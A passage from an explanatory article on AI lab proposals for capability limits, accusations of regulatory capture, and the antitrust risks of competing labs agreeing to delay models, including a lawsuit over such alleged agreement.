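OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs could then meet the limit while their models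 became more dangerous, much as a platform can meet a target for handling reports without making users safer.

Opponents suspect the labs' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because large labs can pay for auditors and withstand months of delay more easily than small ones can. Applying the rules only above a high threshold of computing power or revenue, as SB 53 does, would reduce the burden on small companies.

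### Why the labs can't simply agree to slow down

In the earlier example of two rival apps, both companies would have earned more if both had kept the safeguard, but neither could afford to keep it alone. Two labs in that position might want to agree to wait. American antitrust law makes this risky because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products can look like one. A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

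Labs may still act separately, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its training. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all. The legal difficulty arises when one chief executive publicly offers to slow down and the others say they agree. After other leaders supported Amodei's September essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). No court has found that the companies agreed to anything.

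Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, while Altman says such work does not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies allowed to discuss when to release models could also protect their prices or shut out a new rival. A law imposing the same waiting period on every large developer would avoid most of that danger, since the companies would not need to negotiate the delay with each other.
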